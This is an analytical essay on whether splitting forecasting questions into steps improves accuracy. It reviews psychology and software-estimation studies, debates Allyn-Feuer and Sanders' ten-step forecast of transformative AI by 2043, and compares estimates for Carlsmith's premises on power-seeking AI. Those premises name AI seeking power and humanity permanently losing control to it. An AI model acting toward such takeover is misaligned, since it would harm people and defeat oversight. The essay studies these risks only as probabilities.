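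The ranges of answers suggest another reason for the pattern. Splitting usually produced higher numbers. Three quarters of the direct estimates for car accidents were below about 1.5 million, so going higher brought people closer to the truth. For Argentine immigrants, the middle half of the direct estimates ran from about 2,000 to 20,000, which was already high enough, while the middle half of the split estimates ran from 4,000 to 550,000.

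Tversky and Kahneman reported that when people multiply probabilities, the product tends to be lower than a direct estimate, which makes a milestone look further off. The experiments on quantities can't show whether the lower estimate is an improvement, because splitting the question helped there largely by raising guesses that were far too low.

Splitting also did little for people who were already close. Across all ten questions, 10.9% of direct estimates and 9.0% of split estimates fell within 10% of the truth. Splitting mainly helped people avoid answers that were wrong by a factor of 50 or 100. If a milestone's true probability is 20%, a forecaster can overestimate it by at most a factor of five but can underestimate it by much more.

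MacGregor and Armstrong also count tiny probabilities as extreme, such as the 1 in 100 million chance that an American will die of botulism in the next year. Their finding may therefore apply to very unlikely catastrophes. It may also apply to the amount of computing needed to train transformative AI, which is enormous and very uncertain. It offers less support for splitting a question whose answer is probably between 10% and 90%.

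### Multiplying probabilities

The closest test of a product forecast is in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988). Thirty-six people forecast real events, including compound ones. They estimated the probabilities of the compound events directly, and the researchers also calculated these probabilities from the participants' unconditional and conditional estimates.

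The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones. (Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.) They were also no better at distinguishing the events that happened from those that didn't. Wright and his co-authors concluded that people may do just as well by judging complicated events directly.

The calculated forecasts did about as well as the direct ones. This fits poorly with Armstrong and Sotala's recommendation to split AI forecasts as far as possible, and with Yudkowsky's view that multiplying stages is a doomed method. The two methods could still make different mistakes. If direct estimates of compound events are usually too high and products too low, they could score about equally even though direct estimates make a milestone look too near and products make it look too far off. The participants also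 had no training in forecasting.

*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the EA Forum, an online discussion site, looks for evidence that multiplying probabilities improves forecasts of yes-or-no events. It quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that few studies had compared split forecasts with a control group. They wrote that many proposals for splitting rested on "an act of faith" or on the fact that it leaves a record of the reasoning. The successes in the review mostly involved tasks other than forecasting yes-or-no events, such as extending a sales graph.

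The contributor suggested that four forecasters could run a useful experiment in under six hours by making 70 forecasts between them, at 20 minutes each, and using decomposition for a random selection. Seventy forecasts are probably too few. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, while someone whose forecasts are all 70%, and come true 70% of the time, averages 0.21.

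With 35 such forecasts for each method, two equally good methods would often differ by 0.04 by chance. The experiment could therefore easily miss a difference as large as the one between a calibrated forecaster and someone who always answers 50%. Detecting a difference of 0.02 would take nearly 700 forecasts per method, although fewer would be enough if people answered each question both ways.

### Averaging over scenarios

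Splitting a question has worked better when people average conditional estimates instead of multiplying a long series of them. To estimate the probability of an event, they choose a related event E, judge how likely the first event is if E occurs and if it doesn't, and average the two answers, weighting each by the probability of that case. Ord and colleagues used this method to account for the chance that an argument is flawed.

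In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions in two experiments. The probabilities calculated from conditional estimates were more accurate than direct ones and changed less when students repeated the questionnaire. The paper's explanation is that random errors partly cancelled and that the calculated probabilities were less likely to be too extreme.

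An invented example shows how the errors partly cancel. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that investment in AI keeps growing, a 70% chance of the milestone if it does, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The overall probability is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20%, or 50%. If each of the three estimates is typically off by 10 percentage points, and the errors are independent, the result is typically off by about 9 points, slightly better than a direct estimate with a 10-point error.

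Correlated errors would undo the benefit. If all three estimates are 10 points too high, the result is 65%, which is 15 points too high and makes the milestone look too near. If all three are 10 points too low, the result is 35%, which makes the milestone look too far off.

The gain also depends on the choice of E. Suppose the milestone has a 95% chance if investment grows and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Almost all of the error in the probability of growth then carries over into the result, and the typical error rises to about 11 or 12 points. Splitting has replaced the original question with an equally hard one about investment. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* gives a general formula for the random error of a combined estimate, which forecasters can compare with the error of a direct estimate.

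Forecasters could also use more than two scenarios, such as investment growing quickly, growing slowly, stalling or collapsing. This might make each conditional question easier, but it requires more estimates. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) criticizes earlier analyses for assuming that people's precision stays the same as the number of scenarios increases. In its own models, which allow precision to change, splitting is never worthwhile, always worthwhile, or worthwhile only near a particular number of scenarios, depending on the assumptions.

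### Estimating how long work will take

*Backward planning* explains that the planning fallacy leads people to underestimate how long a task will take, even when they know that similar tasks took longer. Applied to AI research, the fallacy makes a milestone look too near. One explanation is that people imagine how the present task will unfold instead of considering how long similar tasks took. Another is that they do consider past tasks but remember them as shorter than they were.

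People may also forget parts of the work, and listing the parts should then help. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* (Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas) describes a 2004 experiment in which Kruger and Evans asked people how many days they would need for their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed everyone they planned to buy for gave longer estimates. Moher writes in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions* that unpacking a task this way reduces the planning fallacy.

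Adding up separate estimates has a similar effect. In three experiments, people allotted more time in total to the parts of a task than others allotted to the whole task, and rounding probably didn't explain the difference. The extra time corrects an estimate that was too short, but it would make the date too late for someone who had already allowed enough time.

Listing parts of a task doesn't always lengthen the estimate, however. Hadjichristidis and his co-authors asked 152 students how long it would take to format a document. The students gave shorter estimates when the question mentioned adding italics and boldface, which is quick, than when it mentioned no part of the job. They gave the longest estimates when it mentioned special phonetic characters, but these weren't significantly longer than when it mentioned no part.

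Estimates also depended on whether the question mentioned an early or a late part of the task. In another experiment, 101 students imagined coming back from a run and getting ready for a date. They gave longer estimates if the question mentioned taking off their running clothes than if it mentioned putting on the clothes they had chosen for the date. Students who read about the later activity listed no fewer activities afterwards but gave each one less time. An AI forecast that mentions only the final stages, such as testing a finished system, might similarly lead readers to expect the milestone too soon. The students gave a single figure for the whole task, so the effect may be weaker when forecasters estimate each stage separately and add up the results.

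Later results on unpacking are mixed. Huang (2021) asked workers on Amazon's online task marketplace to unpack a to-do list and found no reduction in the planning fallacy. Carney (2023) found that unpacking lengthened estimates only under aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance events such as traffic or illness. Much of the uncertainty about AI comes instead from not knowing what the work requires. If Carney's result applies to AI forecasts, listing the steps might do little to correct dates that are too early.

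Software projects resemble AI research more than shopping does. In *Decomposed versus holistic estimates of effort required for software writing tasks*, Connolly and Dean (1997) asked advanced programming students to predict how long they would take to complete whole projects and their parts. The students were sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic, but they were nearly always overconfident. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails of the distributions they had given. Neither splitting the projects nor training reduced this overconfidence, but a procedure that encouraged students to set generous upper and lower limits did.

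In Jørgensen's *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, professionals estimated two real projects at the Norwegian branch of an IT consultancy.

Seven teams each estimated the working hours for two projects, one as a whole and the other by adding up estimates for its activities. The projects had taken 1,340 and 766 hours. Adding up activities gave an average error of 23% on the larger project and 31% on the smaller, compared with 45% and 55% for estimating the whole. Five of the seven teams were more accurate on the project they had split.

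Teams had about 90 minutes to add up activities and only 60 to estimate a whole project, which gave splitting a slight advantage. Splitting also did not make teams less overconfident. With either method, they gave on average an 86% chance that the true figure would fall inside their range, but it did so only 43% of the time. Jørgensen mentions an earlier study by Moløkken in which software professionals who added up activities were more over-optimistic than those who estimated whole projects. In an AI forecast, the same error would put the milestone too early.

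### Parts missing from the list

None of these methods helps with a part that nobody lists. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied this problem in 1978 using fault trees, diagrams that divide a failure into its possible causes. When the researchers removed branches from a tree, participants should have moved those branches' probability to the branch for all other causes. The participants moved far too little of it, as if they had barely noticed that branches were missing.

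Suppose a forecaster lists reasons why an AI milestone might not happen by 2040. The listed reasons total 60%, and "anything else" gets 5%, which leaves a 35% chance of success. If the forecaster omits two of those reasons, worth 20% between them, "anything else" should rise to 25%. A forecaster who raises it only to 10% gets a 50% chance of success, which makes the milestone look too near. Leaving out alternative routes to the milestone makes it look too distant.

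Adding "or anything else" is therefore a weak safeguard. Hadjichristidis and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Sloman and colleagues on the probability that someone dies of disease. Estimates fell when the question mentioned pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis "or any other disease", apparently because people concentrated on the causes listed. This also qualifies Yudkowsky's complaint that listing the ways something could fail makes failure look more likely. A list that reminds people of serious problems can have that effect, but a list of minor ones may make failure look less likely.

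### When splitting improved accuracy

Splitting worked when the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment, people disagreed less about each part of the wheat question than about total production, and splitting reduced the error from 45.7 to 6.9. For the question about Argentine immigrants, they disagreed as much about each part as about the total, and splitting made the error almost ten times larger. Before splitting a question, forecasters can ask several people to estimate both the parts and the whole, and compare how much they disagree. The chance of a tenth step towards AI may well be harder to judge than the chance of the milestone itself, because people have to assume nine earlier successes that nobody has seen.

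Splitting a question also improved estimates when errors could cancel, as in the experiments that averaged over a related event. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later review, warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors. It recommends combining several people's estimates and splitting the same problem in more than one way. For an AI milestone, one list of steps might cover the technology and another the funding, but the two may share the same error if the same enthusiast wrote both.

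The quality of the list of smaller questions also seems to matter. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon compared 11 students who devised their own smaller questions with 11 who received a ready-made set. Those who devised their own did worse on both problems, although the difference could have been due to chance. Jørgensen's teams used a standard list of activities that their company had applied to most of its projects. AI forecasters usually have to write their own list, and they have no completed project to check it against for omissions.

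Finally, splitting helped when people had no close precedent. Jørgensen found that teams estimated whole projects accurately only if they could recall very similar ones, and advised other teams to estimate each activity and add up the results. Transformative AI has never arrived before, so this favours splitting the forecast, provided that forecasters know more about the steps than about the whole.

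## The forecast that put transformative AI by 2043 below 1%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered their forecast in the Open Philanthropy contest in June 2023. They estimated the probability of transformative AI by 2043, defining it as AI that could do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour. That work includes plumbing and nursing, so the milestone requires robots as well as software.

Sanders and Allyn-Feuer knew more about some of the steps than most forecasters do. Sanders had researched transistors for a doctorate, advised chip companies and worked as a research engineer at OpenAI. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. Sanders had also done well in forecasting competitions, but mostly on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and told readers not to give that record much weight.

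The table lists their ten steps. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AI | 60% | 60% |
| People invent a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
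| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't derail progress | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The probabilities of the five technical steps multiply to about 1.1%, and the chance of avoiding all five derailments is about 38%, so the technical steps lower the forecast more than the derailments do. A reader who considered every technical step certain but accepted the five derailment estimates would still get a forecast of only about 38%. Running cost has the largest effect of any single step, and treating it as certain would raise the forecast from 0.4% to 2.5%.

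Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to substitute their own numbers and predicted that readers would struggle to get above 10%. The average step in the table is 58% (the geometric mean, because the steps are multiplied). A 10% forecast needs an average of 79%, and a 50% forecast needs 93%. These averages are high because there are ten steps, and any list of that length would need the same ones. In the earlier example of fast and slow worlds, the correct probability for most of the steps, given success at the previous ones, was about 90%, although each had only a 50% chance judged from today. Whether 79% is too high here depends on how much success at the early steps raises the probability of the later ones.

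The estimate also depends on how the milestone is defined. One reader thought the contest was really about AI dangerous enough to threaten humanity, which could be expensive to run and have no robots. Dropping the steps that require low running costs and robots, and keeping the other eight, gives 4.2%, about ten times the original figure.

### How a brain estimate led to 16%

To estimate running costs, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started with the human brain. They estimated, partly from the size of the artificial neural network needed to imitate one biological neuron, that each synapse (a connection between two neurons) performs the equivalent of roughly a million operations per second. A brain with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would then perform the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second.

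The forecast used a range of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵ operations per second for early systems, which allowed for AI ten thousand times more efficient than the brain or ten thousand times less.

To see why the price was such an obstacle, suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and costs $2.50 an hour to run. Matching a brain at 10²⁰ operations per second would take 100,000 chips and cost $250,000 an hour, 10,000 times too expensive. At 10²¹ it would be 100,000 times too expensive. That agrees with the paper's statement that hardware and software together had to improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

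The forecast includes a scenario with a future chip 100 times as cost-effective as the H100, a leading AI chip in 2023. Reaching that in 20 years would require doubling the computation per dollar about every three years. In the example, the cost would fall from $250,000 an hour to $2,500, or from $2.5 million to $25,000. The rest of the saving would have to come from AI that needs between a hundredth and a thousandth of the brain's computation. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who criticized the forecast on the EA Forum, read it as giving about a 20% chance of a thousandfold improvement on the brain. The 16% is therefore mostly a judgement about how efficient AI software can be, compared with one particular estimate of the brain's computation.

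Christiano thought this estimate was far too high, because AI already did some things well with much less computation. If driving uses 1% of the brain, the estimate implies that it should take 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations per second, but he believed self-driving cars used about 10¹⁴. Sanders replied that the same wide uncertainty would have given a range of 10¹⁴ to 10²³ for driving, so the result was surprising but not shocking. He added that the cars coped badly with unfamiliar places and so had not really matched human drivers.

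The reply is reasonable up to a point, but when a result falls at the very bottom of a range spanning nine orders of magnitude, the range was probably too high. Sanders said he could easily be persuaded to lower the brain estimate somewhat, and that lowering it by one or two orders of magnitude would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16% probability for running cost. That probability would then be 26% to 36%, and the whole forecast would be 0.65% to 0.9%.

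Another commenter pointed out that in 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 already wrote text for much less than the $25 an hour one might pay a person to write something similar. This doesn't show that the step will be met, because the step concerns the cost of nearly all work, including work that GPT-4 couldn't do. But it does suggest that comparing AI with the brain is a poor way to predict the cost of a particular task. Both points suggest that 16% is too low and that the forecast therefore puts transformative AI too far off.

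### Two checks for fairness

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the multiple-stage fallacy. They wrote that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they checked whether they had overlooked alternative routes or used unconditional probabilities.

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, who made the forecast, argued that their steps were general enough to cover almost any route to transformative AI. The algorithm step, for example, doesn't specify a type of algorithm. Their one firm technical assumption was that AI in 2043 would run on silicon transistors from expensive factories, and they defended it at length. One commenter with a doctorate in alternatives to silicon largely agreed, giving new computing technologies a 1% chance of running AI on a global scale by 2043.

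On conditional probabilities, they pointed to the estimates they had adjusted for a world close to transformative AI, such as those for chips, regulation and war. They also assumed that such a world would have fewer natural pandemics and more engineered ones.

The critics mostly accepted that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had tried to condition their estimates, but doubted that the two had gone far enough. Some thought the list of steps was itself the problem.

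### When one advance makes up for another

Christiano compared the forecast to a puzzle about five independent quantities, each of which follows a bell curve. Their sum has a 50% chance of being above average, but the chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Anyone who multiplies the five separate chances to estimate the chance for the sum gets an answer 16 times too low.

Sanders replied that the forecast multiplied conditional probabilities, not unconditional ones. Christiano pointed out that this doesn't answer the objection. The five quantities are independent, so the conditional probabilities are also 50%. Multiplying them correctly gives the chance that all five are above average, but a high sum doesn't require that, because a high value for one quantity can make up for a low value for another.

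Something similar could happen with the cost of running AI. Suppose it has to fall 10,000-fold, and better algorithms and better hardware are each expected to deliver a hundredfold improvement, with an even chance of doing better or worse. A forecaster who requires a hundredfold improvement from each will get a probability of 25%. But a 1,000-fold improvement in algorithms and a tenfold improvement in hardware would also be enough. If the uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the correct probability is 50%.

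Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for this within the running-cost step by combining a range of computing needs with a range of prices. Christiano missed that at first but corrected himself. The problem is more likely to arise between steps, because better algorithms also reduce how many chips companies need, and better software can make a crude robot more capable.

One of the more useful exchanges was about robots. Christiano thought that sufficiently powerful AI could do physical work with existing robot bodies. Sanders replied that plenty of people around the world would happily control a robot remotely for $1 an hour, yet companies hardly ever hire them to do it. If human intelligence can't make today's robots worth using, the bodies must be a serious obstacle. This is good evidence about AI with roughly human abilities, but Christiano meant AI well beyond that level. Nobody can test what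 such AI would do with the same machines, so the 60% estimate for robots remains open.

The estimate for chips and power depends heavily on how much computation AI needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought training an early system might take between 3 × 10³⁰ and 3 × 10³⁵ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second completes about 3 × 10²² in a year, so training would take between 100 million and 10 trillion chip-years. With chips a hundred times better, it would still take between one million and 100 billion. At the low end, a large company could perhaps train the system without a massive expansion of the industry. At the high end, the expansion in the forecast might not be nearly enough.

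A commenter who expected AI to need much less computation thought the world probably already had enough chips. If running costs fall below $25 an hour, a low computation requirement is more likely, so the chance of having enough chips should also be higher. Sanders said the later estimates took this into account. It is hard to tell from the 46% alone whether they did so sufficiently.

A different problem with the algorithm step is that its meaning is unclear. When Christiano asked what the 60% referred to, Sanders said this meant a 40% chance of having no algorithm by 2043 that could learn nearly any human task "with realistic amounts of time and compute". But learning time is the subject of the next step, and the amount of computation largely determines the one after that. If an algorithm is already realistic in both respects, the chances of fast learning and low running costs should be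 considerably higher than for one that merely works in principle. Counting the same difficulty at more than one step makes AI look too far off.

Christiano made a related complaint that the forecast used the slow arrival of self-driving cars to argue that algorithms were inadequate, that computing was too expensive and that machines learn slowly. Any one of these could explain the delay. A forecaster who treats the delay as strong evidence for all three lowers three factors because of one observation, so the errors in those factors are likely to be correlated.

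### Whether AI has to learn faster than people

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that transformative AI by 2043 depended on AI learning faster than humans, and gave that a 40% chance. Some skills are slow to learn because each attempt depends on the results of the last. Chief executives, for example, spend years learning to deal with customers, staff and investors. AI that had to learn every job at that pace could easily miss the 2043 deadline.

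Several readers found this puzzling. One noted that AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, started from random play and became better than any human in three days. Sanders replied that a computer can simulate Go perfectly and work out who won, but it can't do this for a job like teaching children to swim. Companies developing self-driving cars had to send fleets onto real roads because their simulations weren't good enough. In another reply, Sanders said it was a mistake to count only the time a computer spends adjusting a network, because developers also have to deploy the system, collect data, retrain it and repeat the cycle.

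Christiano doubted that AI systems would take very long to learn physical skills. A person can learn most of them within ten years, and he estimated that having 10,000 copies of an AI system practise at once would cut that time at least tenfold. Existing methods seemed to need about 10,000 rounds of practice in sequence, so a task that takes an hour per attempt would take a little over a year to learn. Another commenter added that once one copy has learned a job, developers can give the skill to all the others, whereas every doctor has to go through medical school.

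Sanders conceded that faster learning would not be necessary if suitable AI existed in 2023. It would become necessary if the AI arrived late, perhaps in 2038, with only a few years left to train it for nearly every human job.

If the algorithms are equally likely to arrive at any time between 2023 and 2043, and training at a human pace takes ten years, half of the possible futures leave enough time without a faster method of learning. If there is a 40% chance of finding a faster method in the other half, the probability for the step is 50% + 0.5 × 40%, or 70%. Using 70% instead of 40% raises the full forecast to 0.7%. If only a quarter of the futures leave enough time, the probability for the step is 55%.

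The example favors the critics if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had already averaged over arrival dates, and Sanders did say that the factor was closely tied to the timing of the algorithms. But the step in their table is the invention of a faster way to learn, which isn't strictly necessary if learning starts early enough. An early start is an alternative route of the kind they had tried to rule out.

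### AI that speeds up the later steps

Christiano thought the biggest disagreement was about research. AI that can't repair a roof might still be able to design chips, robots and better ways of training AI. People can do research after about 20 years of experience, and he reckoned that AI running at ten times human speed could get the same experience in two years. If so, the later steps would happen in a world with far more researchers than there are today.

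Sanders also expected AI to speed up progress, but not nearly as much. OpenAI had about 400 employees at the time. If AI automated half their work, they could do the work of 800, which he thought was useful but not enough to change everything. Progress would then depend on the tasks that were hardest to automate and on the number of chips available for experiments. He also pointed out that companies weren't hiring the millions of clever people already available outside AI, which suggested that a shortage of such people was not the main limit on AI progress.

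Another commenter replied that human-level AI would be much better value than another employee at the same hourly price. It could work around the clock, pass on what it had learned and work in any field, and companies could start or stop using it instantly. Sanders agreed that AI would be easier to copy and improve than people, and called his own argument "pretty squishy". He suggested to Christiano that if AI improved itself quickly, his conditional probabilities would look too low and too independent.

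Sanders pointed out that if training transformative AI takes an enormous number of chips, that AI can't help build the factories that make them, because it doesn't exist yet. Only earlier, weaker systems can help. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had tried to condition on those systems, so the dispute is about how much they could do.

Sanders's estimates for later dates give a rough idea of how faster progress would change the forecast. The paper put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at 41%, and when a commenter asked about 2053, Sanders guessed 3%. If help from AI fitted 30 years of progress into the 20 years before 2043, the probability by his own guess would be about 3% instead of 0.4%. It might be less in practice, because faster research doesn't speed up physical processes such as concrete setting.

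In its 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project expected AI that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress by much. If that forecast is roughly right, automated researchers would have about 16 years to work on running costs, robots and chips before 2043. The 60% estimate for algorithms would then look too low, and the estimates for later technical steps would probably need to rise too. But people who doubt that AI can replace researchers so soon have no reason to accept this correction.

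### Derailments and strokes of luck

The last five numbers are easy to misread. The 70% for war is the chance that no war delays transformative AI beyond 2043, not the chance that no war happens, and Sanders thought most wars wouldn't cause such a delay. For severe depressions, the paper used a risk of about 0.5% a year, or 10% over 20 years, and in effect assumed that half of them would cause a long enough delay, which gives the 95% in the table. One commenter thought only one depression in ten would, because earlier financial crises had not visibly affected the size of AI models or the strength of chess programs. That would raise the factor to 99%, which hardly changes the total.

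War matters more because Nvidia depended on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for its most advanced AI chips. Sanders expected the loss of TSMC to delay AI by a few years, since Nvidia would have to compete for space in other companies' factories, adapt its designs and wait for new factories to open. Whether that delay pushes AI past 2043 depends on when AI would otherwise have arrived. If it was equally likely to arrive in any of the 10 years before the deadline, a five-year delay would make it miss the deadline half of the time, compared with a quarter of the time if the range was 20 years.

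A forecaster who becomes more optimistic about the technology should therefore become less worried about delays. Halving the 30% risk from war, for instance, would raise the probability of avoiding that delay from 70% to 85%. If the forecaster changes only the technical steps, the total will be too low.

A critic who went through the steps one by one found a clearer failure of conditioning. The forecast's estimate of the risk of war should assume that chip production has already expanded massively, in which case Taiwan would probably be much less important than it was in 2023. Sanders called this "a great criticism" and accepted that the estimate might have been too closely tied to where companies made chips at the time. He had checked for exactly this error, which suggests how hard it is to avoid.

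The critic also questioned the order of the steps. If the technical steps were completed only just before 2043, a war or pandemic would have little time to derail progress. Sanders explained that the technical estimates assumed no derailments, and that the later factors gave the chance of staying on course in a world that would otherwise produce transformative AI by 2043. This makes the multiplication consistent, but it also means that a reader can't estimate the later factors without a view on when the technology would have been ready.

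The 70% estimate for regulation could be too high or too low, because two opposing effects are plausible. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that rapid progress towards transformative AI would make governments more likely to intervene. The critic argued that heavy regulation would also slow progress in algorithms and chips, so success at those steps is evidence that governments have not intervened much. A separate factor for delay caused by AI covers the possibility that an advanced but expensive system advises people to slow down. One reader wondered how this differed from regulation, since people would still have to act on the advice.

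Another reader noticed that it was easy to think of more disasters, such as the collapse of American democracy or AI hacking the power grid, and suggested estimating the chance of all serious setbacks together. This combined estimate is a useful check on the existing list. The five derailment factors imply a 62% chance that something delays AI past 2043 in a world otherwise on course. A forecaster who finds 62% too high when asked directly has reason to recheck the separate estimates.

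The list also includes steps for events that could delay AI, but omits events that could speed it up. A war over Taiwan, for example, might lead governments to invest heavily in AI. One commenter gave a 20% chance that an invasion would make transformative AI by 2043 more likely, and a higher chance if the war began by 2030. The critic who had objected to the war estimate proposed three events that might make up for delays: a race between countries, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive superintelligent system, and an economic boom that greatly increases investment in AI.

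If each of the three scenarios has a 5% chance of bringing transformative AI forward to 2043, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Including them raises the forecast from 0.4% to about 14%. Even with a 1% chance for each, it rises to 3.3%. Sanders agreed that the paper hadn't given these scenarios explicit probabilities, and that it was "very reasonable" to include them and get much higher numbers.

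The 5% figures were only illustrations, and the critic admitted that they might be too high. If the technology is decades behind schedule, a burst of investment may not make up the delay, whereas a small setback can easily stop a plan that would barely have succeeded. But even at 1% each, the three events would contribute more probability than the main route.

### How much the corrections change

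Correcting individual estimates raises the forecast less than one might expect. Suppose the estimate for algorithms rises from 60% to 80%, for learning from 40% to 55%, for running cost from 16% to 36%, and for avoiding a war-related delay from 70% to 85%. The product is then 2.0%, five times the original forecast but still very low. A reader who accepts most objections to particular numbers could therefore still be much closer to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders than to a forecaster who expects transformative AI by 2043.

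To put the probability well above 10%, a reader has to disagree more strongly with the forecast, and more about how the steps fit together than about the size of any one factor. The reader has to think that AI research will accelerate the remaining steps together, that progress on one step can make up for slow progress on another, or that events outside the list could bring the date forward.

Sanders said he would lower his forecast if self-driving taxis still struggled with crowded car parks in 2030. He would leave it about the same if they were widely used across the United States but rare elsewhere. He would raise it sharply if the cars could quickly learn to drive in places with unfamiliar signs and rules, so that companies expanded rapidly across all countries. This would be evidence about both algorithms and learning speed, but not much evidence about whether companies can build a cheap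 robot plumber.

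## What panels and surveys answer when the question is split

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made all ten estimates themselves, so their forecast doesn't show what result other people would have reached from the same list. A dozen reviewers and a panel of skilled forecasters have given their own estimates for another chain, six premises about dangerous AI, which makes that comparison possible.

### Six premises about catastrophe

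Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI seeking power over humans causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defined an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity. The milestone is a disaster, but the chain starts with a premise about the arrival of AI that makes plans, understands what it could gain from power over people, and outperforms the best humans at some work that brings power, such as science or persuasion. This is less demanding than transformative AI, which has to do nearly all economically valuable work.

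In 2023 the company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, about the same premises. Each figure in the table is conditional on the premises above it being true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Such AI becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
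| A safe version is much harder to build than a dangerous one that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of this AI seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power to it | 40% | 5% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

Compared with Carlsmith, the superforecasters thought this AI was more likely to arrive and more likely to be hard to make safe, but much less likely to cause a catastrophe. Someone who saw only their final estimate of 1% might have thought they were sceptical about AI progress.

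Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, apparently without publishing new figures for the premises. Small increases would have been enough, since raising each 65% to 74%, each 80% to 91% and each 40% to 46% doubles the product to 10%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

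Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked 12 people to review the argument and give their own numbers. The table shows ten of the reviewers. Each row gives the product of a reviewer's separate answers and, in the last column, the reviewer's overall estimate.

| Reviewer | AI by 2070 | Incentives | Hard to make safe | Major damage | Loss of power | Catastrophe | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
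| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
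| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 1.7% | 2% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |

Another anonymous reviewer, who gave mostly upper and lower limits, put the overall chance below 0.001%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI catastrophe, used fewer steps and got at least 77%.

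The table offers little evidence on whether direct estimates differ from products, because nearly all of the overall estimates match the products so closely that the reviewers probably just multiplied. Kokotajlo is the exception, with an overall estimate about one and a half times the product of his answers. He had raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern, and presumably trusted his overall judgement more than the arithmetic.

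The superforecasters' overall 1% is about five times the product of their six figures. This looks like the same pattern, but each superforecaster may have been consistent, because those figures summarize a group, and multiplying a group's typical answers can give a much lower number than its members would get individually. For the nine reviewers who answered all six questions, multiplying each reviewer's own answers gives products that average 11%, while averaging the answers to each question first and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6%. The second result is about half the first because people who give high answers to one question tend to give high answers to others, and averaging first removes that correlation.

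They also answered two questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people across most kinds of work. They gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance of out-of-control AGI causing an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives a 2.4% chance of catastrophe, compared with 1% from the six premises. The extra 130 years could explain the difference. They gave the AI in Carlsmith's chain an 80% chance, twice what they gave AGI, so how near AI looks depends heavily on how it is defined.

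### Chains that lead to safety

Soares objected to the direction of the chain as well as its length. In Carlsmith's version, several things have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, so preventing any one of them is enough for safety. Soares thought it more natural to list what has to go right for humanity to survive. Like Yudkowsky, he thought people were reluctant to give very high probabilities.

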